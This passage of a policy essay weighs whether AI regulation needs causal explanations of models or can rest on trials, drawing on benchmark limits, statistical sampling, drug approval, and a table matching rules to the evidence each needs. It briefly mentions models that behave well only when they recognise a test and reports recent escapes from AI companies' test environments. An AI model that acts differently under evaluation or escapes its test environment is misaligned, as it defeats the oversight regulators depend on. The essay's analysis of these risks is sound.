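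4. A good benchmark score therefore cannot assure a regulator that the model will behave well in new cases, however large the benchmark is.

For example, a regulator might test a talking toy with a few safe requests and a few dangerous ones. By chance, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no safe one does. A model that refuses any request containing that word gets a perfect score, but it will still answer "provide instructions for building a bomb".

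Stanovsky and colleagues do not expect interpretability research to fill the gap soon. Proving that a large model has even a trivial property for every possible input, such as always starting a sentence with a capital letter, takes an impractical amount of computation. Circuit analysis cannot yet supply the theory either. Mahale found that defensible analyses of one small model often led to conflicting accounts.

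They therefore want regulators to look at how people use a system and disregard its scores. Where a malfunction would be too serious, as in medical devices and border control, AI could not act on its own, and a human operator would have to oversee its output and answer for it. Where society accepts the risk, as in games and spam filters, products would carry warning labels like those on cigarettes, and users would decide for themselves. Regulators would choose which uses belong in each tier.

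The argument is incomplete because some predictions do not need a causal theory. Suppose testers draw 3,000 requests at random from those that children actually make, and the toy responds safely to all of them. The testers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 such requests, whatever happens inside the model. Opinion polls can similarly predict votes without a theory of why people vote as they do. Stanovsky and colleagues object that developers keep changing a model until it passes, so even a secret benchmark becomes a poor guide. A regulator can largely avoid this problem by drawing a fresh sample for each version.

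Random sampling does not help when conditions change. The result for the toy would not cover a stranger trying to trick it, a new version of the model, or a model that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Stanovsky and colleagues are therefore right that nobody can guarantee a deep learning system's safety in all circumstances. A regulator can still make a narrower claim, such as that a particular version fails less than once in 1,000 requests in ordinary use.

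Regulators of older technologies could not guarantee more than this either. In the 1990s, airbags killed some children and small adults in low-speed crashes, although the theory in the car example suggests that low speeds are safe. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge such failures, but argue that engineers, unlike AI developers, have a theory they can correct after an accident.

The human operator is the weak point of the two-tier proposal. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, explanations made reviewers more confident but not more accurate. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise that an operator may become a "rubber stamp" and call for research on the problem. But a regulator must test people and software together to find out whether operators catch errors, so the stricter tier also depends on evaluation. Rules based on use would also have missed this year's escapes from OpenAI's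 and Anthropic's test environments.

### The comparison with drugs

Medical practice gives reason to doubt that approval needs a causal theory. Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, has pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which opposes black-box medical AI, calls this the best objection to avoiding such systems.

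London argues that in a field with incomplete causal knowledge, careful testing is better evidence than a plausible explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Choosing a less accurate AI model because people can understand it may likewise lead to missed diagnoses or unnecessary tests. London would instead restrict each system to the tasks for which researchers have verified its accuracy. London's argument conflicts with Rudin's case for readable models only where the readable model is less accurate.

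A well-known pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate but readable model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the prediction was accurate for patients who received standard care, and that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs that care. But someone has to notice such a pattern before anyone can restrict the model's use, and that is much easier with a readable model.

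Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on this dispute and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. They conclude that explanations are not necessary when a clinician makes the decision, but find the case against autonomous black-box systems compelling. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fairness requires explanations when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. A patient who loses a place in intensive care has a claim to reasons even if the system is usually right.

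The comparison with drugs supports approving some AI systems based on trials alone, but it depends on conditions that AI often does not meet, such as the product staying the same. A lithium tablet sold today contains the same active ingredient as the tablets in the trials, whereas Google changed the model behind its tutor during the trial in Sierra Leone.

Regulators also approve a drug for a stated condition and dose, while people ask a general chatbot about almost anything. London's restriction to verified tasks suits software that reads eye scans, but no one could verify every task people give a general assistant. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* adds that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because someone has to understand and control the ways they can fail.

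Finally, the patients in a trial have to resemble later patients. Drug results often carry over to new hospitals, but AI results may not carry over even to another hospital in the same city, according to a critic of London's argument whom Blackman and Veerapen quote. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many images from a Thai hospital because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen reply that hospitals can detect this kind of problem by examining how the developer trained and tested the model, without an explanation of each result.

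A diagnostic tool with one use and a fixed version can come close to meeting all these conditions. A regulator could reasonably approve it after a good trial without understanding how it works internally. A general chatbot that changes every few months does not meet them, and unlike a drug, it may recognise when it is in a trial.

Drug regulation also shows that rules can lead companies to produce evidence. Thalidomide, which doctors prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants. As Stanovsky and colleagues recount, the US responded by requiring more rigorous trials and making manufacturers prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it.

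### Which rules need which evidence

Rules differ widely in how much a government needs to know before adopting them. The table starts with the least demanding.

| Rule | What the government needs first | Cost of getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, model registration | A definition of an incident or a covered model | Some companies do unnecessary paperwork |
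| Disclosure of tests and results | A list of what companies must report | Weak tests may reassure the public |
| Access for outside evaluators | Qualified evaluators and security rules | Evaluators miss dangers or leak secrets |
| Reasons for individual decisions | An agreed method and a way to check it | People receive misleading reasons |
| Extra testing or security above a threshold | A measure that roughly ranks models by risk | Safe models bear costs and some dangerous ones escape them |
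| Restriction or recall | Evidence of a specific danger | The public loses a useful product |
| Approval before release | Evidence that one version is safe enough for a stated use | The regulator blocks safe products or endorses dangerous ones |

Of these rules, only the duty to give reasons depends directly on explanations. Evidence about a model's internals could strengthen an application for approval, but trials can replace it when the product is stable and its use is narrow.

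How good a threshold's measure must be depends on what happens to models that exceed it. Casper and colleagues defend crude measures such as computation when they trigger only registration, since a mistake results in some paperwork. Such measures would be a poor basis for a ban. A government can therefore start with a rough threshold for extra testing and use the results to design a better one.

A regulator needs less scientific knowledge to restrict a model than to approve one, because tests are better at finding a danger than at ruling one out.

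Mature tests would therefore improve rules that require approval before release, as in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, more than other rules. With today's tests, a strict regulator might have to reject most frontier models, while a lenient one would approve them on weak evidence and give the public false confidence. A regulator could instead permit a particular version, with stated safeguards and an expiry date, without certifying that the model is safe.
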